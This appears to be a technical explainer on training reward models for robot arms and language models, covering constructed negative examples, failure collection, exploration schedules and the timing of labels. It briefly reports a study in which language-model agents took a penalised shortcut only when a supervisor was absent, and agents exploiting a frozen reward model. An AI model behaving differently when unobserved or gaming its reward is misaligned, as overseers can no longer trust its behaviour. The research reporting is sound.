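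The complete training mixture did produce a useful reward. With the 8-billion-parameter version of RoboReward, a robot arm's success rate rose from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey onto a towel and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. With a person's success labels as the reward, the success rates reached 75% and 90% on the same tasks. The team didn't train policies with a version of the reward model trained without constructed negatives, so these results don't show how much the negatives contributed.

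### Running the video backwards

A reversed video can show progress being lost. Zhang and colleagues take a successful video of T frames, stop at a random frame i and then play k frames backwards:

frames: 1, 2, …, i, i − 1, …, i − k

labels: 1/T, 2/T, …, i/T, (i − 1)/T, …, (i − k)/T

With T = 100, i = 60 and k = 30, the label rises to 0.60 and then falls to 0.30. If the arm has just gripped the cup at frame 60, the result looks as if it then loses its grip. Elapsed time no longer predicts the label, because it keeps increasing while the label falls.

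Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 17 simulated tabletop tasks that were not in the training data. Each task had only two failures, two near-successes and two successes, which came from policies at various stages of learning. Without reversed videos, the rank correlation with the true order fell from 0.82 to 0.56, and the average score difference between neighbouring levels of quality fell from 0.41 to 0.27.

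The complete system also worked for training policies. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of training raised average success over five tasks from 12% to 68%, while training with another learned reward raised it from 8% to 10%. A person signalled success in these experiments, so the policies didn't depend on the reward model to recognise a finished task.

Some reversed videos are physically impossible. Zhang and colleagues argue that this does no harm, since the model will never have to score such sequences in use. But those sequences don't prepare it for real failures either. A reversed lift shows the gripper lowering the cup carefully, whereas a dropped cup falls quickly, lands on its side and may roll off the table. A reversed pour shows nuts rising back into the cup, while a real spill leaves them on the table. Reversing a success also can't produce an attempt with the wrong object.

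### Pairing successes with recorded failures

Robometer also uses mismatched instructions and reversed videos, but it can also compare a success with a real failure that has no progress score. If both attempts have scores for partial completion, the one with the higher score is treated as better. Every video in a pair has eight frames, so the model can't use length as a sign of quality.

This method doesn't imitate failures, so it can cover only recorded ones. Comparing two attempts also doesn't show which moment made one of them worse. Labels from automatic collection can be unreliable. In one of Robometer's sources, a vision-language model had judged success, and Liang and colleagues removed 45% of the recordings for wrong labels, impossible tasks and similar faults.

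They then measured the effect of adding comparisons and failures. One set of tests used new recordings from three universities, in scenes absent from the training data. The other used LIBERO-90, a set of simulated household tasks that they kept out of training. "Progress only" means training on progress labels alone. "With comparisons" adds pairs made from reversed videos and mismatched instructions, and the last row also adds failed attempts.

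| Test | Training | Frame-order correlation | Rank correlation | Success-failure gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen scenes | Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Unseen scenes | With comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Unseen scenes | With comparisons and failures | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| LIBERO-90 | Progress only | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| LIBERO-90 | With comparisons | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| LIBERO-90 | With comparisons and failures | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

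In the unseen scenes, the three models have nearly the same frame-order correlation, which a model could score well on just by tracking elapsed time, while the success-failure gap quadruples. (Averaging over the six collections of recordings gives the progress-only model 0.81 instead of 0.93, because it scored 0.20 on one of them.) The rank correlation is Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. If there are no ties, a rise from 0.31 to 0.64 means the share of correctly ordered pairs goes from about 66% to 82%.

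In the unseen scenes, two-thirds of the increase in the gap came from comparisons that needed no recorded failures. Reversed videos seem to have contributed most. Removing them from the full training mixture reduced the gap from 0.32 to 0.15, while removing only the pairs of differing quality reduced it to 0.24 and removing only the mismatched instructions reduced it to 0.26. These results are better evidence for constructed negatives than RoboReward's benchmark, because the test failures here were recorded by people on real robots.

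On LIBERO-90, adding failures doubled the gap. The team made both the added failures and the test failures by adding random noise to the actions in successful demonstrations, and this similarity may explain part of the improvement. Noisy actions are also unlikely to produce a mistake that looks deliberate, such as carrying the cup smoothly to the wrong plate.

Better discrimination helped policies learn. Liang and colleagues trained policies from scratch to close a drawer and a microwave, with five runs for each reward. Policies learned faster with the full model than with the two reduced ones, and needed a quarter to half as many samples as with a reward only for success. The team chose tasks on which policies trained with the success-only reward eventually succeed nearly 100% of the time, so the experiment measured learning speed rather than final performance.

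However, including failures in the training data doesn't guarantee a large success-failure gap. The team fine-tuned a general vision-language model on about 11,000 recordings that included failures and corrections, and its gap was below 0.01. Robometer, fine-tuned on the same recordings, had a gap of about 0.3. The smaller dataset was apparently enough to adapt a reward model that could already tell success from failure, but not enough to turn a general model into one.

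### Which real failures to collect

Thiruvenkadam and colleagues compared four sources of real or simulated failures on the same five tasks:

| Source | How the failure comes about | Cost of one episode | Main drawback | Episodes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-guided robot | A person moves the arm through a mistake, resets the objects and replays the movement on camera | Highest | Takes the most time from both operator and robot | 5 |
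| Policy attempts | An existing policy tries the task | About half as much | Nobody controls which failures occur | About 20 |
| Human video | A person makes the mistake with their own hands | Much lower | Shows a hand instead of a robot | 20 |
| Simulation | A program alters a successful movement in a digital copy of the scene | Lowest after set-up | Looks and behaves differently from the real scene | 30 |

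Three of the sources also included one success per task. People scored the real episodes from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and the simulator scored the simulated ones. The program that made the simulated failures could spoil an attempt in seven ways, including failing to grip, bumping an object, stopping partway, letting go early and aiming beside the target.

The team used each source to adapt a separate copy of Robometer. It then trained policies on three tasks with a real robot: removing a lid, pouring, and stacking cups. Each reward combined Robometer's progress score with a person's success label, and each policy had 20 trials per task.

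The unadapted Robometer did worst on cup stacking, where training with it cut success from 45% to 5%. Average success over the three tasks was 40% with the unadapted model and between 60% and 73.3% with the adapted ones. Failures from the hand-guided robot gave the best result, but the cheaper sources came close despite showing human hands or simulated scenes.

The ranking of the sources is uncertain, because the difference between averages of 73.3% (44 successes in 60 trials) and 60% (36 in 60) could easily be chance. The improvement over the unadapted model is more convincing, but much of it may come from avoiding the collapse on cup stacking. If the unadapted reward had left that task at 45%, its average would have been 53%. Each condition also seems to use a single training run, so the trials don't show how much the results would vary between runs.

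To compare the sources in more detail, the team scored 250 attempts by two other policies. With five episodes per task, all four sources improved Robometer's ranking of these attempts. The hand-guided robot helped most, followed by human video, which helped more than policy attempts. At five episodes per task, simulations worked equally well with or without realistic textures. At ten, only the realistic ones improved the model further, but the two versions also used different simulators.

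More data didn't always help. Ten policy attempts per task worked as well as five hand-guided failures, but 20 made the model worse than it was without adaptation. Simulated failures helped up to about ten per task, but at 25 to 30 the model again did worse than without adaptation. Using more than five human videos made little further difference.

The team trained for three steps per episode, so doubling the data also doubled the length of training. Longer training alone could have made Robometer lose some of what it had learned or fit the new episodes too closely, so ten may not be the limit. To separate the two effects, a team would have to vary the number of episodes while keeping the number of training steps fixed.

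Results on recorded attempts also predicted robot performance poorly. Across 15 combinations of reward and task, the correlation between ranking quality and the trained policy's success rate was 0.40, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.139). For success detection, the correlation was only 0.24. Before building RoboReward, Lee and colleagues had found a much stronger correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and policy performance in simulation. They compared a general vision-language model with versions of it from different stages of fine-tuning on simulated episodes, and these models probably differed more in quality than the rewards in the 15 combinations. Tests on recordings seem useful for identifying a bad reward model but unreliable for choosing between decent ones.

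### Labelling what went wrong and when

A single score for a failed attempt leaves out much of what an observer could report. In *RoboFailAtlas*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 124,354 simulated attempts at 85 tasks by an existing robot policy, about 70% of which failed. They labelled individual events in 29,500 of the attempts, recording when each event happened, what went wrong (36 types), which task condition remained unmet (15 types) and whether the robot recovered (three possibilities).

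In one attempt to open a microwave, the robot's gripper slips off, and the robot tries again and succeeds. A success label would not record the slip. Among the attempts with detailed labels, 379 of the 8,988 successes contained an error of this kind. The progress labels also count only steps that remain valid, so progress falls if the robot undoes one.

A vision-language model drafted the labels, and people checked samples and corrected the ones that automatic tests had flagged. On a subset that people labelled independently, two people agreed 92.5% of the time, and the model's drafts matched the final human labels 82.2% of the time. Automatic labels this detailed therefore still need checking.

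Zhao and colleagues trained a reward model to predict both progress and errors, and combined its predictions into one reward:

reward = change in progress + success score at the end − penalty for errors − penalty for unmet conditions at the end

Suppose the arm drops the cup, and progress falls from 0.6 to 0.3. With an error penalty of 0.1, the reward for that step is −0.4. If the arm knocks the plate but progress stays the same, the reward is −0.1, whereas a reward based on progress alone would be 0.

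The team trained policies on five simulated tasks, starting each time from a policy trained on demonstrations. Average success rose from 38.0% to 50.6% with the combined reward, but only to 40.0% with a learned reward for progress and success alone, and to 40.8% with the simulator's correct success signal. Both learned models had trained on failures, and the progress-and-success model predicted progress slightly more accurately. The benefit therefore seems to come from penalising specific errors rather than from better estimates of progress. Whether such penalties work as well on a real robot is still unknown.

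In this dataset, spreading failures over more tasks also made the reward model less accurate on some of them. With the total fixed at 4,739 attempts, training on 50 tasks instead of 10 reduced the average progress error across all 50 from 0.18 to 0.13, but raised it on the original ten from 0.12 to 0.14. A team with one task to solve should therefore collect most of its failures on that task.

### Choosing a first batch of failures

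No experiment has tested a complete procedure, but these results suggest a reasonable order of work for the arm that always succeeds:

1. List the ways the arm could fail. Start with those that look most like success, such as the wrong plate or the empty gripper from RRM-Bench-1K's contrast suites. Include dangerous errors, even if they are rare. If someone will train a new policy from scratch, add clumsy early attempts, since McKinney and colleagues found that reward models can guide beginners badly.
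2. Stage one or two examples of each failure and score them with the current reward model. Give priority to any type that scores nearly as high as a success. Keep these recordings for testing.
3. Make negatives from the existing successes. Reverse some videos, cut others short and change instructions, preferably to name another object in the same scene. Retrain the model and score the staged failures again.
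4. Collect about five real failures per task, concentrating on the types that still score too high. Guide the robot by hand when a specific mistake matters, and use human video when robot time is scarce. Attempts by a weaker policy, or with random actions, can reveal mistakes that nobody thought of.
5. Record a success to go with each failure, using the same objects, camera and starting position. Otherwise the model may learn to recognise the recording session. If a scene can look half finished at the start, include failures that begin that way.
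6. Mark when each attempt went wrong and which condition remained unmet, and give the final state a partial score. For a few dozen episodes a person can do this by hand.
7. Train one copy of the model on five failures per task and another on ten, with the same number of training steps. Compare both with the unadapted model on the staged failures, one type at a time, and check that successes still score high.
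8. Train a policy briefly on the best one or two candidates before collecting more, and have a person judge its attempts.

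## Exploration and random actions: what kind and how much

If an arm keeps repeating its usual movements, labelling more of them won't add new kinds of outcome. A random action sometimes leads to an outcome the policy would not have produced, and once someone labels it, the reward model has a contrast to learn from. In the earlier example of the two grips, one random return to the handle could have begun to correct the arm's bias towards the rim. But random actions produce failures far more easily than successes, so the right amount of randomness depends on whether the data lacks failures or successes.

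### What random actions are likely to find

Take a one-step task with ten possible actions, only one of which succeeds, and a policy that picks the good action 0.1% of the time. The chance that 200 trials contain no success is 0.999^200, or 82%. Now let the agent choose at random on a share ε of its steps, with ε = 0.1. The chance of the good action on each trial becomes

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109

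and the chance of no success in 200 trials falls to 11%. The expected number of successes rises from 0.2 to about 2, which is progress, though a reward model may still overlook two successes among 198 failures.

Random exploration is much less likely to find a sequence of actions than a single action. *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto, 2020) gives the chance of any particular sequence of k random actions as (ε/A)^k, where A is the number of available actions. If success needs three successive actions that the policy never chooses, the chance with ε = 0.1 and ten actions is 0.01³. If each episode offers one opportunity to start the sequence, the agent finds it about once in a million episodes.

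Random actions produce failures more easily than successes. Suppose a policy performs a 20-step task perfectly without exploration, and any wrong action makes the episode fail. If the policy acts at random with probability ε = 0.1, and a random action is right one time in ten, each step goes wrong with probability 0.09. About 85% of episodes (1 − 0.91^20) then fail.

An obvious response to missing successes is to raise ε, but this soon backfires, because random actions also spoil the steps that the policy already gets right. Suppose a task has T steps and the policy gets all but k of them right. If any wrong action is fatal, the chance of success is

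(1 − 0.9ε)^(T − k) × (ε/10)^k

which is highest at ε = k/(0.9T). For a 20-step task:

| Missing actions | Best ε | Episodes per success at that ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | About 480 |
| 2 | 0.11 | About 54,000 |
| 3 | 0.17 | About 3.4 million |

With three missing actions and ε = 0.5, the agent would need about 200 million episodes per success. Real tasks usually take fewer, since many different movements can put a cup on a plate, but the number should still rise steeply with each missing action. Random steps can supply one missing action, but for longer gaps a team is better off with demonstrations or easier starting points.

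### Kinds of exploration

| Kind | What the agent does | Where it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent random steps | Picks a random action on a share ε of steps | Missing failures, or one missing action | Rarely completes a sequence |
| Held random actions | Repeats one random action for several steps | Reaching distant states | Can push against a wall or run off an edge |
| Random stretch, then the normal policy | Acts randomly for a few steps, then continues as usual | Near misses and recoveries | Depends on what the policy can do afterwards |
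| Higher sampling temperature | Chooses its less likely actions more often | Language models, where most random tokens are nonsense | Adds little where the policy is nearly certain |
| Novelty bonus | Earns extra reward for unfamiliar states | Early training, before the reward model is useful | Also pays for irrelevant novelty |
| Disagreement bonus | Earns extra reward where several reward models differ | Behaviour that the labels leave uncertain | Disappears if all the models make the same error |

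Independent random steps tend to cancel out, so the arm jerks left, then right, and stays roughly where it was. Dabney and colleagues instead hold each random action for a random number of steps n, with probability proportional to 1/n², so 24% of holds last at least three steps. In the one-in-a-million example, this raises the chance of producing the three missing actions to roughly one in 400 if they are all "move right". The chance falls to about one in 2.7 million if they are three different actions, because the first two holds must each end after a single step.

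Dabney and colleagues tested holding each random action for several steps on 57 Atari games, using an agent called R2D2. This raised the agent's median score from 16.4 to 17.8 times the human level, while a novelty bonus reduced it to 11.1. The bonus often did better on the few games known to need difficult exploration, but significantly worse on the rest. The rewards were the games' own scores, so the experiment shows how exploration affects a policy, but not whether it improves a reward model. Dabney and colleagues also expect holding to do badly where there are many hazards that end the episode immediately, which is arguably the case for a table with a breakable cup on it.

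Random actions can also come in a single stretch. If each 20-step episode contains one stretch of three random actions, starting at a random point, the agent completes a sequence of three missing actions about once in 18,000 episodes. The normal policy still chooses the other 17 actions, so the randomness does not spoil them. If the agent instead decides independently at each step whether to act randomly, it needs 190 times as many episodes, even with the best ε.

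Temperature rescales the policy's own probabilities instead of replacing them, making each probability p proportional to p^(1/τ) at temperature τ. If the policy gives its most likely action 99.1% and each of nine others 0.1%, each of the nine rises to about 0.9% at τ = 1.5, close to the effect of ε = 0.1, and to about 2.5% at τ = 2. But an action that starts at one in a million reaches only about 0.1% at τ = 2, whereas ε = 0.1 would give it 1%. Temperature therefore suits cases where the policy ranks its alternatives sensibly. The clearest case is a language model with 100,000 possible tokens, because a uniformly random token will nearly always spoil the sentence.

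### Varied behaviour before the first labels

At the start of training, the policy's behaviour is usually too poor to be worth comparing. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, observe that a random policy neither covers many states nor behaves coherently, so people find its clips hard to judge. PEBBLE delays the first question. For 10,000 steps the agent trains only on a novelty reward:

reward = log (distance from the current state to its k-th nearest neighbour among the states visited so far)

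The agent gets more reward for reaching a state far from everything in memory than for reaching a familiar one. By training on this reward, it learns to produce sustained, varied movements, which a random policy seldom does. After this training, the system collects preference comparisons, fits the reward model and trains the policy on the learned reward. PEBBLE also keeps all its past experience and rescores it whenever the reward model changes.

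The main experiments used three simulated walking or running tasks and six robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. A program judged the comparisons, preferring the clip with more true reward. On the three movement tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 comparisons matched the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward. An updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method did not match its own learning algorithm trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 comparisons.

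Most of that difference isn't evidence for exploration, since PEBBLE also uses a more data-efficient learning algorithm. Two narrower comparisons are better evidence. On a four-legged walking task, adding the novelty phase to a version that already rescored its memory improved learning speed and final performance. Adding it to the older method helped on two of the three movement tasks. Lee and colleagues attribute the benefit to more informative comparisons, but the novelty phase also gives the policy a head start on movement, and the experiments don't separate these effects.

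If the state includes every joint angle, the arm with the cup can earn novelty reward by waving in empty air. If it includes only the cup's position and tilt, the arm has to touch the cup to earn anything, and the clips will show behaviour that a rater can rank.

### Bonuses for disagreement

Novelty ignores the labels, so it pays for unfamiliar states whether or not anyone's judgement of them is in doubt. A method called RUNE uses the labels to decide where to explore. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, train three reward models on the same comparisons, with different starting weights and different random batches. The agent's reward is

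total = mean of the three scores + β × standard deviation of the three scores

where β starts at 0.05 and shrinks by a fixed proportion at every step. The team tried three rates of decay, which halve β after about 700, 7,000 or 70,000 steps.

RUNE limits scores to between −1 and 1, so the standard deviation of three scores can't exceed 0.94 and the bonus can't exceed 0.05. Even a bonus this small may be enough when the reward model scores everything nearly alike, because the bonus is then the main difference between actions.

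RUNE's team added the bonus to PEBBLE on six simulated robot-arm tasks, each with two budgets of comparisons and five runs per setting. Averaged over the twelve settings, final success rose from 86% to 96%. RUNE did better in ten of them and equalled PEBBLE in the other two, where both succeeded every time. Here are four of the settings:

| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
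| Close a door | 500 | 80% | 100% |
| Close a window | 500 | 86% | 99% |
| Unlock a door | 2,500 | 64% | 80% |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 5,000 | 80% | 90% |

The individual differences are weak evidence. On the door-closing task with 500 comparisons, PEBBLE's average of 0.8 and standard deviation of 0.4 are consistent with four successful runs and one complete failure, so RUNE's whole advantage there may come from a single run. The consistency across settings is more persuasive. RUNE also learned faster than three bonuses that ignored the labels, although all three improved on PEBBLE alone: one for unfamiliar states, one for surprising results and one for disagreement among models that predict the next state.

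Liang and colleagues also compared learned and true rewards on a door-opening task, using states that a random policy had visited. The reward learned with RUNE was closer to the true one, which is the improvement a team with one-sided data needs. But RUNE started from PEBBLE's varied behaviour and error-free preferences generated by a program, so the experiment doesn't show that exploring where reward models disagree can correct a system that judges all behaviour the same way.

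An exploration bonus based on disagreement between reward models may not lead an agent to an unseen success. If three models trained only on failures score that success 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01, the bonus is about 0.0002 and the agent has almost no reason to try it. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that makes this less likely. It builds an ensemble of 100 small networks on top of a language model and adds to each one a second network with random weights that training never changes. On labelled examples, the trained network can learn to compensate for the fixed one. On other examples, the fixed networks tend to make the ensemble's scores differ. This can still fail if the features that all the networks share don't distinguish a success from a failure.

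*UBP2* (2026) chooses actions by planning ahead with a learned model of the environment, whereas RUNE's policy has to learn from experience which actions lead to uncertain states. UBP2 combines uncertainty about the reward, about what will happen next and about long-run value. Once it has used its allotted comparisons and the uncertainty has fallen, it switches to an ordinary learned policy.

### Labelling behaviour that never happened

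A person can also label imagined failures, which break nothing. ReQueST, a method from Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, works as follows:

1. The agent collects unlabelled behaviour, and the system trains a simulator on it.
2. The system searches for imagined episodes of four kinds: ones on which several reward models disagree, ones with high predicted reward, ones with low predicted reward and ones unlike anything already labelled.
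3. A person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and the system refits the reward models.
4. When the person is satisfied with the reward model's judgements, the agent acts in the real environment.

The imagined episodes with high predicted reward reveal behaviour that the reward model wrongly scores as good. The episodes with low predicted reward supply bad examples, and Reddy and colleagues included them partly to balance the labels.

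The clearest test of ReQueST was a navigation task with a goal in one corner and a trap in the other. During training the agent started near the goal, so it rarely came near the trap, whether it followed the reward model or acted at random. In the final test it started near the trap. ReQueST's reward model recognised 100% of the unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap. The two comparison methods, which labelled only real behaviour, learned about none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. One of those methods used uniformly random actions, so random exploration doesn't help if it can't reach the missing outcome.

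Reddy and colleagues designed the task to have this gap, and used a program to label the steps. They also let ReQueST place the agent anywhere on the map, including places it could not reach through any sequence of actions. In a car-racing game, ReQueST worked best when its imagined episodes were kept physically possible. In a third test, on handwritten digits, the training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9 and the final test only 0 to 4. ReQueST could generate images of the missing digits and ask for labels, but its image generator had already been trained on pictures of all ten. A robot team can't count on having a simulator trained on such complete data, and if the data never shows a cup standing on the plate, the simulator may be unable to show one there.

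*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea again with real people. An agent had to eat three apples on a platform without walls. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring to provide data for the simulator, and labelling simulated clips took another 10 hours. The resulting agent ate two apples on average. A standard algorithm with the true reward learned to eat all three, but even in the best case it fell off more than 900 times first. ReQueST's training involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events, all of them contractors' mistakes.

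The study also shows how few successes random behaviour can produce. Only about 10 of the first 500 imagined clips, which came from random actions, showed the agent eating an apple. When people marked only good, unsafe and neutral moments, the trained agent ate barely one apple. The version that ate two had graded labels that rose as the agent approached an apple, and a hand-written bonus for eating one. With so few successes to label, the agent seems to have relied heavily on partial credit.

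### Exploration for language models

With fewer than 20,000 labels, Asghari and colleagues' system matched the usual method trained on 200,000. The usual method collects all its comparisons from the starting policy. In their system, the language model writes 16 answers before each comparison, picking every token from the five most likely, and the ensemble helps to choose two of them. Not all of this tenfold reduction comes from exploration, since updating the policy and reward model continuously gave a large improvement even without the ensemble. The labels also came from a larger model that imitates human raters. Asghari and colleagues' projection of a thousandfold reduction at a million labels is an extrapolation.

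Theorists are still working out which uncertainty exploration should target. The usual principle is *optimism*, which means treating uncertain behaviour as if it were good and trying it. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proves that existing optimistic methods can explore inefficiently, and instead directs exploration at uncertainty about the reward differences that matter most for improving the policy. For example, it may be very uncertain which of two ways of dropping the cup a rater would prefer, but knowing this won't help the arm reach the plate. The proofs cover a simplified setting without prompts. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly bases its exploration bonus on uncertainty about the gap between two answers, given the comparisons so far, while *General Exploratory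 Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) steers towards little-explored answers without estimating uncertainty directly.

Other recent papers report that simple exploration bonuses can make a model's behaviour too random or aimless. *POPE* (2026) added an entropy bonus, which rewards less predictable choices of the next token, when training a model on problems it almost never solved. The model's choices rapidly became more random early in training, and it never recovered. *Count Counts* (2025), which rewards language models for novel reasoning, warns that exploration becomes aimless when nearly every step earns a bonus. Its method therefore filters the bonuses and scales down those that remain.

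When a model mostly succeeds, a bonus for unusual answers can be too weak to encourage exploration. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and any answer earns up to λ for being different from the others. A wrong answer then earns at most λ. If the model is right with probability p, the average reward is at least p, so once p exceeds λ, a wrong answer has a negative advantage however unusual it is. *Poly-EPO* (2026) makes this point with λ = 0.5 and avoids the problem by rewarding sets of answers together. A team that only wants failures for its reward model may not need to change the main policy's training, because it can collect them with a separate exploring policy.

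A capable policy may also never look for alternatives. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) put language models in a small grid world with a shortcut that cost them reward only when a supervisor was present. The models went straight for the shortcut when the supervisor was away and never discovered the safe path around it. They didn't explore because they were already good enough at reaching the goal, not because the path was hard to follow. Increasing their size from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters didn't solve this.

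### How exploration can mislead a reward model

Failures produced by random actions may not resemble the policy's own failures. Like the noisy demonstrations in Robometer's tests, they seldom include smooth mistakes, such as carrying a cup to the wrong plate. Examples of those have to come from earlier versions of the policy or from staged mistakes.

The reward model may also learn to recognise randomness instead of quality. If a perfect policy fails only when a random action disturbs it, every failure in the data contains a jerk. Suppose there are 100 such failures and 100 smooth successes. A reward model can label them all correctly by detecting the jerk, without using the cup's position. Now add 50 episodes in which the arm jerks, recovers and puts the cup on the plate. The best score that a jerk detector can give to jerky episodes is 50/150, or 0.33, which is too low for the recoveries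 and too high for the failures, so the model can now reduce its training error by using the cup's position. Short stretches of random actions followed by the normal policy are a good source of recoveries. To test for the problem, a team can keep some jerky successes and smooth failures out of training, then score them with the reward model. If the smooth failures score higher, the model's scores depend on how the arm moves more than on whether it succeeds.

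An agent that can tell when it is about to explore may learn nothing useful from exploring. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of their own environment, points out that such an agent could treat exploratory steps as a separate case. The arm might learn that the handle works during exploration and still use the rim the rest of the time. This could happen by accident if the arm explores in every tenth episode and its policy receives the episode number. Choosing exploratory steps at random and giving neither the policy nor the reward model any signal that marks them removes the obvious clues.

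Random exploration can also be misleading, because an action can have different consequences when it is rare. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a would-be security guard whose interviewer can judge character. One unpredictable theft might go unpunished, but a guard who steals as a matter of policy won't get the job. Similarly, a person who hands cups to a robot may patiently pick up the one it drops in a hundred, but walk away if it drops every second one. A robot that dropped cups only occasionally while exploring would underestimate the harm of dropping them often. This matters only where people or other agents respond to the robot's habits, so it doesn't affect a robot arm working alone at a table.

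Too much exploratory data can also hurt performance on the task. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) found that such data covers a wider range of states, which helps agents that can't collect more. But on two difficult tasks, four-legged running from camera images and picking and placing an object, agents trained only on exploratory data did much worse than those trained on task-directed data. Many of the exploratory episodes had nothing to do with the task. Those agents were learning policies and world models, but training a reward model on exploratory data could also waste labels on irrelevant behaviour, so it seems sensible to mix exploratory and task-directed data.

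Exploration can also cause damage. If a robot arm drops a cup in 20% of its exploratory episodes, it will drop 200 cups in 1,000 episodes. Limits on speed, force and reach should therefore apply to random actions too. Rahtz and colleagues point out that a porcelain cup held above a stone floor goes from safe to broken almost instantly, so there are few nearly unsafe states to learn from. They suggest practising with plastic cups, in the hope that what is learned carries over to porcelain ones.

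### A schedule for ε

No study has tested a rule for setting ε from the balance of labels, but based on the arithmetic, it seems reasonable for the agent to explore in a randomly chosen half of its episodes and follow its normal policy in the rest. People label both halves, and the team counts the labels from each half separately for each task, because only the normal episodes show how good the policy is.

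If the arm nearly always succeeds, the team can choose a target share of failures f and start with

ε = (10/9) × [1 − (1 − f)^(1/T)]

for a task with T steps and ten actions. For 20 steps and a target of 20% failures, this gives ε = 0.012, far below the usual 0.1. The formula assumes that any wrong action is fatal, so on a forgiving task it will produce too few failures and ε will have to rise. If the arm nearly always fails, 0.05 is a reasonable start, because that is close to the best rate for one missing action in a 20-step task.

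After every 100 exploring episodes, the team adjusts ε according to how often the rarer outcome occurred:

| Share of the rarer outcome | Arm that nearly always succeeds | Arm that nearly always fails |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Double ε, within safety limits | Double ε, but not beyond 0.2 |
| 5% to 30% | Keep ε | Keep ε |
| Over 30% | Halve ε | Halve ε |

The middle band is wide because small counts are noisy. A true share of 10% will usually appear as 4 to 16 episodes in 100, so narrower limits would make ε rise and fall because of noise alone.

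If the always-failing arm still has no success after a few hundred exploring episodes at different values of ε, more randomness is unlikely to help. The team should try random stretches or held actions if it has reason to think they suit the task. Otherwise, it should add successful demonstrations or start some episodes closer to the goal.

Exploration can stop once successes and failures each make up at least 10% of normal episodes, because the policy is then producing contrasting examples on its own. It should resume if either share falls below 5%. An arm that learns well will go from nearly all failures, through a mixed period, to nearly all successes. Once nearly all its episodes are successes, the team should switch columns and restart exploration from the much lower ε.

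The shares of success and failure labels show only whether the data contain enough of both outcomes to compare. If both are well represented but the success-failure gap on the probe set doesn't grow after refitting, raising the random-action rate ε further won't fix the reward model. The team should then check for noisy labels, features that don't distinguish the outcomes, or a reward model that has learned to detect jerky movements.

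## Choosing what to label and when to retrain

An exploring arm may put the cup on the plate once in 100 attempts, but that success has no effect on the reward model until someone labels it and the model trains on the label. Meanwhile, the policy keeps training on the old scores. If those scores put the successful movement slightly below the arm's other movements, and each policy update makes it 20% rarer, it still occurs in 0.64% of attempts after two updates but in only 0.11% after ten. A label at that point can still correct the reward model, but the arm may have to find the movement again before the policy benefits. The delay does less harm to methods such as PEBBLE, which keep old attempts and rescore them.

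### Labelling throughout training

Christiano and colleagues tested whether the timing of labels matters by gathering them all at the start of training instead of throughout it. A program supplied 700 labels for each simulated robotics run and 5,500 for each Atari run. Training on these early labels worked poorly. In Pong, where a player scores when the opponent misses the ball, it sometimes produced agents that learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to very long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. Christiano and colleagues attribute the poor results to the change in the agent's behaviour during training. An untrained Pong player loses nearly every point, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and few won ones.

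Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, added demonstrations to make the early clips more varied. They first trained the policy to imitate an expert player, then collected comparisons. In some runs they also paired every initial clip with a clip of the expert and automatically labelled the expert's as better, which turned 500 labelled pairs into 1,500. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where points are rare, agents made no progress from comparisons alone. Demonstrations helped greatly in both games, and the automatic labels helped further. The same labels lowered scores in Breakout, where the expert had played badly.

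Ibarz and colleagues also trained a new agent on each game using the frozen reward model from a successful run. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model kept learning, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Its reward from the model rose steeply while its game score collapsed, which suggests that it was exploiting the reward model rather than that the model was rating all behaviour alike. When labelling continued, new labels could lower the reward for such behaviour as soon as it became common, and the team saw no lasting exploitation.

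In later work on language models, repeated labelling reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, used a large reward model in place of human raters. In each round, they collected comparisons of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 prompts, refitted a smaller reward model and trained the policy on it. With a single round, the true score fell below zero once the policy had drifted far from its starting point. After four rounds, it stayed positive at the same distance, but a small gap between learned and true scores remained. Improvements were small after the third round.

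### Which attempts to compare

A reward model learns from the differences between two attempts, so two equally hopeless ones make a poor comparison. Suppose the reward model scores an attempt as

R = w × (cup on plate) + v × (distance the arm moved)

where "cup on plate" is 1 or 0, and w starts at 0. If a rater compares two attempts that both ended with a dropped cup, w cancels out of R(A) − R(B), so no answer can change it. A tie pulls v towards zero, which is mildly useful. If the rater has to choose, the choice will probably be arbitrary and push v in an arbitrary direction. When the rater compares a drop with a success, w stays in the difference and the answer raises it.

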